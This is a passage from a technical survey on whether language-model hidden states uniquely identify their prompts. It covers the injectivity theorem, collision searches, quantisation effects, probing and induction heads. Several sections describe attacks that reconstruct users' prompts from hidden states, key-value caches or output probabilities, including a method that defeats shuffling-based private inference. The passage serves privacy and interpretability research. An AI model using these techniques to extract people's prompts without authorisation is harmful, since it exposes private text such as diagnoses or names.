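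The measurements so far don't settle whether the last piece of a split word can still be identified from its late state. In the successful splits that Busigin and Pinter studied, that state had an average cosine of about 0.95 with the state of the unsplit word. Two vectors with that cosine are nearly parallel, but the component of one perpendicular to the other is still about 31% of its length. That component is large enough to identify the piece if it differs consistently between pieces.

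## Why different prompts leave different hidden states

A probe may fail to identify the last token of "northeastern" from a late hidden state even if no other text would have produced exactly that state. In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues posted a proof that causal models give different prompts different hidden states. They published a version with the same title and central claim at ICLR 2026.

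### What the theorem covers

Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a prompt $s$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's learned numbers, its parameters. The theorem covers causal models with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head per layer and vectors of at least four numbers. Every operation in the model must be *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness explained below. The starting parameters must come at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. Training then takes some finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the resulting model satisfies

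$$s\neq s'\ \Longrightarrow\ r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of prompts at once. The probability refers to the random starting parameters, not to the prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't allow each model a few rare collisions. Almost every model has none at all.

The theorem concerns the last token of a prompt, but it applies to every position. In a causal model, the state at "dog" in "my dog is hairy" is also the last state of the prompt "my dog". So no state at "dog" can equal a state at "cat", whatever the two contexts are.

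Sutter, Minder and colleagues had proved a related result a few months earlier, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, that result covers only models at random initialisation. It also concerns the full set of hidden states, showing that if two prompts differ at some position, their states at that position differ. This leaves open whether "my dog" and "the dog" could have the same state at "dog".

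### Varying the weights instead of the text

Some parts of a transformer are not injective, layer normalisation among them, so a proof cannot go through the network block by block and show that each one keeps its inputs apart. Nikolaou and colleagues instead hold two prompts fixed and vary the parameters. They study the squared distance

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide.

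A toy model shows why this helps. Let the state at "dog" be a single number, $e_{\text{dog}}+a\,e_w$, where $e_w$ is the embedding of the previous word and $a$ is the strength with which attention adds it. For "my dog" and "the dog",

$$h=a^2\,(e_{\text{my}}-e_{\text{the}})^2 .$$

The prompts collide only if $a=0$ or $e_{\text{my}}=e_{\text{the}}$. Each condition describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of possible values for $a$, $e_{\text{my}}$ and $e_{\text{the}}$. A plane has no volume, or *measure zero*, so a random point from a continuous distribution lies on it with probability zero.

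A real model has billions of parameters and no such short formula, but the same conclusion follows if $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the smooth activation functions tanh and GELU are real-analytic. So are their sums, products and compositions, and their quotients when the denominator is never zero. A transformer combines operations of these kinds.

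Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which could be zero, so the proof relies on the small positive constant that implementations add to the variance. The causal mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which is not a real number. Nikolaou and colleagues instead multiply the exponentials of those positions' original scores by zero, then divide the remaining exponentials by their sum. That sum is always positive because each position can attend to itself.

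An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. This isn't guaranteed for functions with a sharp bend. Suppose a state is $\max(0,wx)$, where $x$ is 1 for "my" and 2 for "the". Then both words produce the state 0 for every negative $w$, which is half of all possible values.

### One setting that separates the prompts

The remaining step is to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, which requires only one parameter setting where $h>0$. This setting doesn't have to resemble a useful language model. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for each pair of prompts.

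When two prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, some choice of parameters gives them different final states. With the attention and feed-forward parameters set to zero, each block adds nothing, so the final state is the input embedding, which is the sum of a token row and a position row. The rows can then be chosen so that the embeddings of the two endings differ.

If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, as "my dog" and "the dog" do, only attention can carry the difference to the last position. The construction switches off everything except one head in the first layer. It sets the embeddings and the head's matrices so that the last position puts almost all its attention on the first position where the prompts differ. The value vector there is non-zero for one prompt and zero for the other, so the states at "dog" differ. This step needs three perpendicular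 vectors that are also perpendicular to the vector of all ones, because layer normalisation removes the mean, so the theorem requires at least four dimensions.

So each pair of prompts collides only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of such sets still has measure zero, so with probability 1 a randomly initialized model has no collisions.

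### Why training does not bring prompts together

Training could in principle undo this. A gradient-descent step replaces $\theta$ by

$$\varphi(\theta)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss and $\eta$ the step size. If this map squeezed a whole region of parameter space onto the collision set, a random start would no longer help. With one parameter, a loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, every starting point lands on zero after one step. With a step size of 0.5, every point moves halfway to zero, and a continuous distribution stays continuous.

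The determinant of $I-\eta\nabla^2L$ measures how much a step expands or shrinks small volumes. It is an analytic function of the parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step is locally reversible and cannot shrink a region to zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution and lie outside the collision set with probability one. The argument holds for any choice of training examples at each step, even an adversarial one.

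The guarantee rules out only exact equality between states. In the example with a step size of 0.5, the parameter never reaches zero, but after 100 steps it is about $10^{-30}$ of its starting value. Training could likewise keep bringing two prompts' states closer without ever making them equal.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to optimisers such as Adam, provided that their updates are smooth. The extension does not cover gradient clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates. These are common in practice, so many large models fall outside its assumptions. Such models lose the guarantee that different prompts leave different hidden states, but this does not mean that any two prompts actually share one.

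### Where prompts can collide

Nikolaou and colleagues describe collisions that someone could build on purpose. If two vocabulary entries have the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. Identical position embeddings can have a similar effect if the rest of the network suppresses other signals of position. Their proof does not cover non-analytic operations, such as rounding or the activation function ReLU, $\max(0,x)$.

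Models with such operations could still be injective, because a theorem's conclusion can hold where its assumptions fail. An undated commentary on the blog Lozeve is therefore wrong to infer that they will not be. Von Strauss expects a related argument to work for ReLU, which consists of two analytic pieces. The residual connection also helps, because it passes a vector on even where ReLU outputs zero.

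Rotary position embeddings create a less obvious exception. The construction for prompts of different lengths needs a separate embedding for each position, as in GPT-2, and models with rotary embeddings don't have one. Suppose such a model receives "dog" or "dog dog", with no special marker in front. In the longer prompt, both positions start with the same vector. Rotary embeddings change the attention weights but not the value vectors, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights. Both positions therefore leave the first layer with the state that "dog" alone would have. The same happens at every later layer, so the two prompts end with the same last-token hidden state for all parameter settings.

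The layer-by-layer version of the theorem by von Strauss allows for such cases. Either some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting, or almost every setting gives all prompts different hidden states. An opening marker, which many models add to every text, removes this particular collision because it has a different value vector and its share of the attention changes with the number of "dogs" that follow.

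Finite precision is a more general limit. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. For prompts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens, well within the model's limit of about 128,000, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some must share a hidden state at the last position. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model with exact real numbers, not a 16-bit copy. Nearly all of the possible prompts are meaningless strings, though, and the count does not identify any two that share a state.

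### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mixed text and a collection of Python code. For each model, they compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision. They found no collisions in any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

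| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models, the minimum distance also stayed well above the threshold. In the smallest GPT-2, it rose with prompt length for short prompts and then levelled off.

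The distances in the first layer are small because two prompts that end in the same token start with the same token embedding at the last position, and only one round of attention has added the difference between their contexts. The increase with depth is harder to interpret, because hidden states also grow longer in later layers. A distance of 0.6 between long vectors may be a smaller relative difference than 0.001 between short ones.

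In a second search, the team took the ten prompts whose last states were closest to another prompt's. They appended every vocabulary entry to each prompt and compared the resulting states, again without finding a collision. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma 3 1B, which has 262,144 vocabulary entries, if they compared only continuations of the same prompt. Each prompt would then give 34.4 billion pairs, and ten would give 343.6 billion. By the same calculation, GPT-2's 50,257 entries would give about 12.6 billion pairs for ten prompts.

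This search tests whether changing only the last token always changes the hidden state, which is the property that recovery by search depends on. This is easier to satisfy than the case where prompts differ only in one early token, because the residual connection carries a different embedding to the last position for every continuation. A random sample of 100,000 texts probably contains few pairs of the harder kind. Even billions of prompt pairs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. The Lozeve commentary calls the collision threshold somewhat arbitrary and treats the search as a sanity check, which seems fair.

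### How far apart the states are

The smallest distance matters because it determines how much error the states can tolerate. Von Strauss calls it the *separation margin*. If $F(s)$ is the last-token state of prompt $s$ at some layer, the margin over a set of prompts is

$$m=\min_{s\neq s'}\lVert F(s)-F(s')\rVert .$$

No two states can meet if an error moves each state by less than $m/2$, where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two states. Errors of $m/2$ or more could move the two closest states to the midpoint between them.

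A second measure, the *co-Lipschitz constant*, divides the distance by the number of positions $d(s,s')$ at which two equally long prompts have different tokens:

$$\alpha=\min_{s\neq s'}\frac{\lVert F(s)-F(s')\rVert}{d(s,s')} .$$

It is meant to capture how far the state moves for each changed token in the worst case.

Von Strauss estimated both for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion, using up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The estimates use the first percentile because a strict minimum depends on a single pair. For the margin, 1% of prompts therefore have a neighbour at least as close as the estimate. No two states were identical at any layer, even though the models ran in 16-bit precision. In Llama 3.1 8B, pairs closer than 0.01 occurred only in the early layers.

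The margins grew with depth, as in the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues. But when von Strauss divided them by the average length of the states in each layer, they stayed roughly constant, so later layers do not separate prompts better relative to the size of their states. At comparable depths, the Llama models had larger relative margins than the Qwen models, and models within each family had similar ones. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the relative margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout training, which means that the hardest 1% of prompts had a neighbour within about a fifth of a typical vector's length.

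As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, relative margins changed little, but the co-Lipschitz constant tended to shrink, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss takes this as a sign that a model responds less to each changed token in a long prompt.

However, the estimation method could explain the decline. It uses 50,000 random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position, so two 16-token prompts differ at about 16 positions and two 512-token prompts at about 512. If the states are equally far apart in both cases, the ratio falls by a factor of 32, regardless of how much changing a single token moves the state. The effect may still be real, since each token in a longer prompt receives less attention on average. Changing one token in a long prompt and measuring how far the last state moves would test this directly.

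### Rounding states and rounding weights

Companies often *quantise* models, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Von Strauss tested what this does to distinctness by running each model normally and then rounding the stored hidden states. With $b$ bits, every entry moves to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid with step

$$\delta=\frac{2R}{2^b-1},$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in that layer, over all prompts.

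At 8 bits there were still no collisions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. By the half-margin rule, no prompts can collide if $\delta<m/\sqrt d$, because rounding moves each of the $d$ entries by at most $\delta/2$ and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. For this model, with 4,096 entries, $R$ must be below about $2m$ at 8 bits and about $m/8$ at 4 bits to meet this condition. Von Strauss reports that the layers meet the 8-bit condition and that the deeper ones fail the 4-bit condition. The agreement with the collision counts is only approximate, because the rule requires the true minimum distance and the estimate is a percentile.

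The collisions come from using one grid for all entries, not from a shortage of codes, since a 4-bit vector with 4,096 entries still has $16^{4096}$ possible values. If the largest entry is 15, the 4-bit step is 2, and every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero. The 8-bit step is about 0.12, which preserves most of these smaller entries. Hidden states often have a few oversized entries, and at 4 bits these can erase the differences in all the others. Von Strauss notes that a separate scale for each entry, or a grid that ignores outliers, could reduce the distortion.

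A collision makes the last token ambiguous only if the prompts end in different tokens. If "my dog" and "the dog" round to the same vector, the first word is lost, but the last token can still be identified as "dog". The count of 1,713 covers both kinds of collision, so it is an upper limit on the cases in that experiment where the last token became ambiguous.

Rounding a model's *weights* changes its parameters slightly, but the network still computes its hidden states with the same smooth operations, so they do not have to lie on a coarse grid. Rounding weights can still create a collision in the toy model, for example if $e_{\text{my}}=0.31$ and $e_{\text{the}}=0.29$ both round to 0.3, or if a small $a$ rounds to zero. In a real model, two words would get identical embeddings only if all of their hundreds or thousands of entries rounded to the same values.

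The theorem gives no guarantee for rounded weights either. The possible settings form a finite grid, which has measure zero, so a result that holds for almost every setting could fail at all of them. But a collision would require the rounded weights to fall on the collision set by coincidence. Rounding the hidden states, by contrast, makes all vectors in the same grid cell identical, whatever the weights are.

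Many quantised models round activations as well as weights while they run. If this rounding made two prompts' states identical at every position, no later layer could separate them. If only their last states matched, later layers could still pick up the difference from earlier positions through attention. Von Strauss applied rounding after the model had finished, so those tests don't cover rounding during the run.

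### Why distinct states may still be unreadable

Different prompts can get the same answer without contradicting the theorem, which is about hidden states. Two different hidden states can both make "yes" the most likely next token. According to the Lozeve commentary, many people on social media tried to refute the theorem by showing that different prompts can get the same answer.

The commentary's own objection is that the result is unsurprising, since only an unusual function would send two discrete prompts to exactly the same point in a space with so many dimensions. This is a fair point about the conclusion, but the proof also shows that gradient descent, which could in principle create collisions, almost never does.

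Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information cannot explain a probe's failure. This is correct for exact hidden states that meet the theorem's assumptions, but it is less helpful for a rounded vector, because differences smaller than the rounding error are lost. The probe's failure also still matters, because a later layer may be no better than the probe at using the information.

Suppose a model assigned each prompt an independent random point in a 768-dimensional space. The points would all be different with probability one. They would also tend to lie far apart, so moderate noise would rarely cause one to be mistaken for another. But the states at "dog" in different contexts would have nothing in common, so no probe could recognise "dog" in a context missing from its training data. The theorem therefore cannot explain why linear probes succeed. Their success depends on whether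 "dog" affects the hidden state in a similar way in every context.

A hidden state could contain the token's embedding multiplied by $10^{-9}$, in directions that also carry a large constant. In exact arithmetic, a linear map could identify every token by subtracting the constant and amplifying the rest. At 16-bit precision, rounding would erase the small term when it was added to the constant, so the token could not be recovered.

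## Recovering the exact text by search

A linear probe has to recognise "dog" in any context without access to the other words, so whatever attention adds to the state acts as noise. The token-by-token search from the first section avoids this problem in causal models. Anyone who can run the model and knows the earlier tokens can compute the state that each possible current token would produce in that context and look for the one that matches the observed state.

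### How a known prefix removes the noise

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words: "my" with the embedding (1, 0), "dog" with (0, 1) and "barks" with (1, 1). The state at each position is the word's own embedding plus four times the average of the embeddings before it. The text "my dog barks" then produces the states (1, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 3). The table shows how to recover the text from these states.

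| Known prefix | State if "my" comes next | State if "dog" comes next | State if "barks" comes next | Observed state | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | my |
| my | (5, 0) | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 1) | dog |
| my dog | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | barks |

At the second position, the context has four times the weight of the word itself. The observed state (4, 1) is closer to the embeddings of "my" and "barks" than to that of "dog", so a direct lookup would return the wrong word. The search correctly identifies "dog" because every candidate in that row includes the same contribution from "my". Real context does more than add a fixed vector, but running the model reproduces those effects too.

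The search needs at most nine checks here, three for each position, although there are 27 possible three-word texts. This gap grows quickly with length. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, the search needs at most about a million checks, although there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible texts.

The search must get each token right before moving on. If it picked "barks" at the second position, it would compute every later candidate with the wrong prefix, so even the correct tokens would no longer match.

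### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SIPIT, short for Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates. Write $F(v;\pi)$ for the state that the model produces when token $v$ follows the known prefix $\pi$, and $\hat h$ for the observed state. SIPIT accepts $v$ if

$$\lVert \hat h-F(v;\pi)\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. It then adds $v$ to the prefix and moves to the next position. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, it makes at most $T\times|V|$ checks.

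The tolerance allows for errors in the observed state. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates that follow the same prefix. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem implies that $\Delta$ is positive with probability one. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon < \Delta/2$, only the true token can pass, by the same reasoning as von Strauss's half-margin rule. In the second row of the table, $\Delta$ is 1, so the search tolerates any error below 0.5.

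The searcher doesn't know $\Delta$ in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or setting it from other hidden states of the same layer.

Trying candidates in random order would mean testing about half the vocabulary at each position on average. SIPIT uses gradients to find a better order. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector $e$, runs the model on the prefix followed by $e$, and measures the squared distance between the resulting state and the observed one. It then uses the gradient to move $e$ a small step in the direction that reduces this distance, tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to $e$, and repeats. The gradients affect only the order of testing, so poor gradients can slow the search but cannot lead to a wrong answer.

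Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 10 of which were random strings of tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, taking 28 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 36 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method that they adapted for comparison, recovered none.

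The algorithm also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

| Model | Vocabulary | Share of vocabulary tried | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | 549 seconds |

These shares amount to about 60 and 270 candidates per token. The share stayed almost constant, so the number of checks grew in proportion to the vocabulary, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Nikolaou and colleagues also present the experiment as evidence of robustness to noise, but it is only if they computed the candidates' states with unrounded weights. Using the same 4-bit model for the search would reproduce its rounding errors, so both sides of each comparison would contain the same errors.

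On GPT-2 prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first, even though each check at the last layer runs more of the network.

### Letting a language model choose the order

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues described the same token-by-token search five months earlier in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), without a proof that it must succeed. They ordered the candidates by the probability a language model assigns to each one as the next token. For example, after "my dog is", "hairy" comes long before "table". This reduced the number of candidates to about 100 per position, and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

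The search also has to allow for rounding differences. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Graphics processors don't always use the same order, so two runs of one model on the same text can give slightly different states. Thomas and colleagues used 50 sample prompts to set a tolerance for each layer, then tested the search on 1,000 other prompts of up to 50 tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, it recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered every prompt exactly at four layers, 99.9% of prompts at layer 21, and 99.7% at layer 26.

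The few errors arose when the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one and the wrong token's state fell within the tolerance. They occurred mostly around line breaks, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The right token usually matched better, but the search had already stopped. The published algorithm stops at the first match, which explains both its speed and its errors. Nikolaou and colleagues, however, write that the method must score the whole vocabulary before it picks a token.

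Li and Subramani's linear probe identified the base form of only 75% of words from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Search recovers nearly every token from late layers of the same model, so most of the probe's errors cannot be due to information missing from the hidden states.

Ordinary web text contains many words split into several tokens, so recovering it exactly includes recovering the last tokens that Feucht and colleagues' probes could no longer read. This doesn't show whether a state stores the last token separately, because the whole word and its earlier tokens together determine the last token.

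### Committing to a token only once

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) separated the two parts of the search that SIPIT interleaves. Their method finishes adjusting a vector $e$ by gradients before it tests any real tokens. It then tests the vocabulary entries closest to $e$ in order of distance and picks the first whose state matches, or the closest entry if none does. They applied it to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using ten-token prompts from web pages.

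| Setting | Maximum steps per token | Candidates tested per token | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps recovered 84% of prompts, so the extra steps probably account for about half of the gain. The most accurate setting may test a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary for a single token.

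SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of the same kind, at 0.65 seconds per token. The high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The failures therefore come from the search, not from states that don't identify their tokens. SIPIT can stop as soon as it reaches the right token, and can search the whole vocabulary if necessary.

The baseline setting got 542 tokens wrong across 450 prompts. Of these, 417 began with a space, which marks the start of a word in GPT-2, and the most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that common function words lie close together in the embedding table, so even a small error in $e$ can put several wrong words ahead of the right one. Function words also have a low own-token share in BERT, but that is unlikely to matter here because the search reproduces the context.

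The counts are limited evidence that some tokens are harder to recover than others. Most tokens in running English text begin with a space, and "the" and the comma are among the most common tokens, so these would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. All the errors occurred in about 149 prompts, at between three and four per prompt, and many probably followed from an earlier error that had spoiled the prefix. Comparing each token's first-error rate with its frequency would be a better test.

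Słowikowski and Majewski's most useful finding is a way to detect failures without the original text. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the accumulated error stays around $10^{-11}$. In failed recoveries, it jumps at the first wrong token and is about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the text. SIPIT's acceptance test gives similar assurance because it accepts only tokens whose states match. Both checks depend on nearly exact copies of the states, and noise would narrow the gap between right and wrong answers.

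Random text offers no protection against a gradient-guided search. Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT on three sets of 50 prompts, each 100 tokens long, and it recovered all 150. Prompts of random tokens took 107 seconds on average, Wikipedia text 129 and text from GPT-2's training data 146. The difference between random tokens and Wikipedia is small compared with the spread of the times. Thomas and colleagues' search tries tokens in the order a language model ranks them, so it would take longer to find a random password, whose tokens rank low, but it would still reach them eventually.

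### Without the weights

All these searches require the model's weights up to the layer in question and the hidden state at every position, starting with the first. If the first four states were missing, the searcher would have to guess the first five tokens together to make a comparison with the fifth state, which for GPT-2 means about $3\times10^{23}$ combinations.

Someone without the model's weights can train an *inverter*, a separate model that learns from paired examples to turn hidden states into text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) treated this as translation, with hidden states as the source language. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, their inverter scored 81.6 out of 100 on token F1, which combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of output tokens that were correct. With the weights, they instead adjusted the input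 embeddings at all positions together, then replaced each with a real token. This method scored 86.9 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, using hidden states from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) describes three attacks for attackers with different resources. Two reconstructed prompts with more than 90% accuracy. The third, for an attacker with few queries and no additional data, typically exceeded 50%.

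Hidden states can also leak through a model's output. The model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix and applies a softmax to get the next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the logarithms of these probabilities reveal the state up to a linear map. The paper's trained inverter reconstructs a hidden prompt from the probabilities at up to 64 steps of a reply. Unlike SIPIT, it isn't guaranteed to be right. For Llama 2 Chat, it exactly recovered 51% of prompts that resembled its training data. On other datasets, it recovered 60% of coding prompts but only 13% of prompts from conversations about helpfulness and harm.

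### When only the last state is available

The injectivity theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that prompt. Token-by-token search fails because there is no earlier state to check the first token against before trying the second. Trying every 16-token text with Llama 3.1's vocabulary would take about $10^{82}$ runs of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

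So far, trained inverters recover only part of the text. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one state into a series of input embeddings, from which a second language model writes out the text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, it reached ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap from 0 to 1, of 0.46 to 0.64 across four models, at the best layer of each. Performance collapsed when states were paired with unrelated texts during training, so the second model was not simply guessing typical Wikipedia sentences.

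Longer texts were harder to recover. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. The recovered texts preserved the topic better than the wording. In one example, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and 18 films became 14.

Anyone with the model's weights can check a guess at the text by running the model on it and comparing the final states. Using the result to improve the guess has proved difficult. Zhao and colleagues also tried Vec2Text, an earlier method that repeatedly revises its guess, but 50 rounds of revision barely improved it. The low scores show only that these inverters cannot extract the missing words, which the state may still contain.

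### Privacy of stored hidden states

Hidden states often leave the machine that produced them. In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers and sends the resulting states to a server, so the text stays on the device. An outside auditor may receive states to check a model for unsafe behaviour. Services also keep a *key-value cache*, which stores the keys and values that attention computes from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work showing that a provider can recover a prompt from the cache of a single layer.

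Anyone who has the model's weights and the states at every position effectively has the text, so Nikolaou and colleagues want data-protection rules to cover those states. They contrast their view with that of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters are not personal data. That argument concerns training data absorbed into the weights, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt. The case for treating a single stored state as the full text is weaker in practice, because nobody has yet shown how to recover long prompts exactly from one. But even an approximate reconstruction could reveal a diagnosis or a name.

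Shuffling the numbers gives little protection. Thomas and colleagues tested a scheme that shuffles both the order of the positions and the entries within each vector. Their search sorted each vector's entries by size before comparing each candidate with all the remaining states, and it recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly. In *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), an attack on shuffled key-value caches recovered every token of 3,000 prompts in all thirteen model configurations, but not the order of the tokens. In a smaller test, a language model then put about 29% of the tokens in the right positions.

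Adding enough noise to the states can prevent recovery in principle, because a large enough error breaks the half-margin rule, but it also disturbs the computation that uses those states. Dong, Meng and colleagues tested rounding, dropout and two kinds of added noise, and found that none stopped their trained inverter without badly degrading the model's output. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes dividing the positions of a text among several parties, so that no party has the complete prefix that the search needs.

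## Whether models use the identity they keep

A probe or a search can show that a hidden state contains a token's identity, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and every later weight that multiplies this entry is zero. A probe would identify the word every time, but the entry could not affect the model's output. To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change it, or disable the parts of the model that read it, and see whether the output changes.

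### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) did this with grammatical properties of words in BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, for example part of speech, from a hidden state $h$. They then applied a projection $P$ that removes every direction the classifier uses, so that $WPh=0$ for every state, where $W$ is the classifier's weight matrix. A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from what remains, so they repeated both steps until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

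They then passed the stripped last-layer states to BERT's output layer, which normally reproduces the visible token 94% of the time on unmasked text. Because deleting any directions from a state may damage it, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
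|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Syntactic relation (41 classes) | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing the part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than random removal did. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the output, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

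The last row shows why this method can't simply be applied to token identity. Removing syntactic relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Removing token identity would do more damage still. A linear probe can exploit any difference between two tokens' average states, so complete removal would mean giving all 30,522 vocabulary entries the same average. Their averages almost certainly differ along all 768 dimensions, and deleting those would leave nothing to test.

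Removing information at an earlier layer has another limitation, because later layers can restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, using unmasked text, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers could have recovered it from other positions, or from traces that a linear classifier misses. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to where BERT uses a property. Probes identified part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11.

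*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applied the same kind of projection to descriptions of objects moving in and out of boxes. It trained probes to detect a "removed" tag at two positions, the object's token and the box's label. Erasing the tag at the object's token in early layers changed the model's answer about that object, while erasing it at the box's label did not. Probes can therefore find the same information in two places even when the model uses it from only one.

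### Copying depends on earlier tokens

The clearest evidence that causal models use token identity comes from how they repeat text. Suppose the input is "my dog is hairy and my dog" and the model is about to repeat "is". An early attention head, the *previous-token head*, has added information about each token to the position after it, so the state at "is" also records that "dog" came before. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "dog" produces a query that matches this record, so it attends to "is" and copies that token's identity forward, which raises the probability of "is". The circuit needs the identity of "dog" at two positions and the identity of "is" at a third. According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are enough for copying in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger ones.

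Researchers find induction heads with random tokens, which a model can repeat only by their identity because they have no meaning as a sequence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used $N=1{,}000$ common tokens, repeated once, and computed for each head the score

$$I=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. This is the average weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest-scoring head in each of eight small models reached 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

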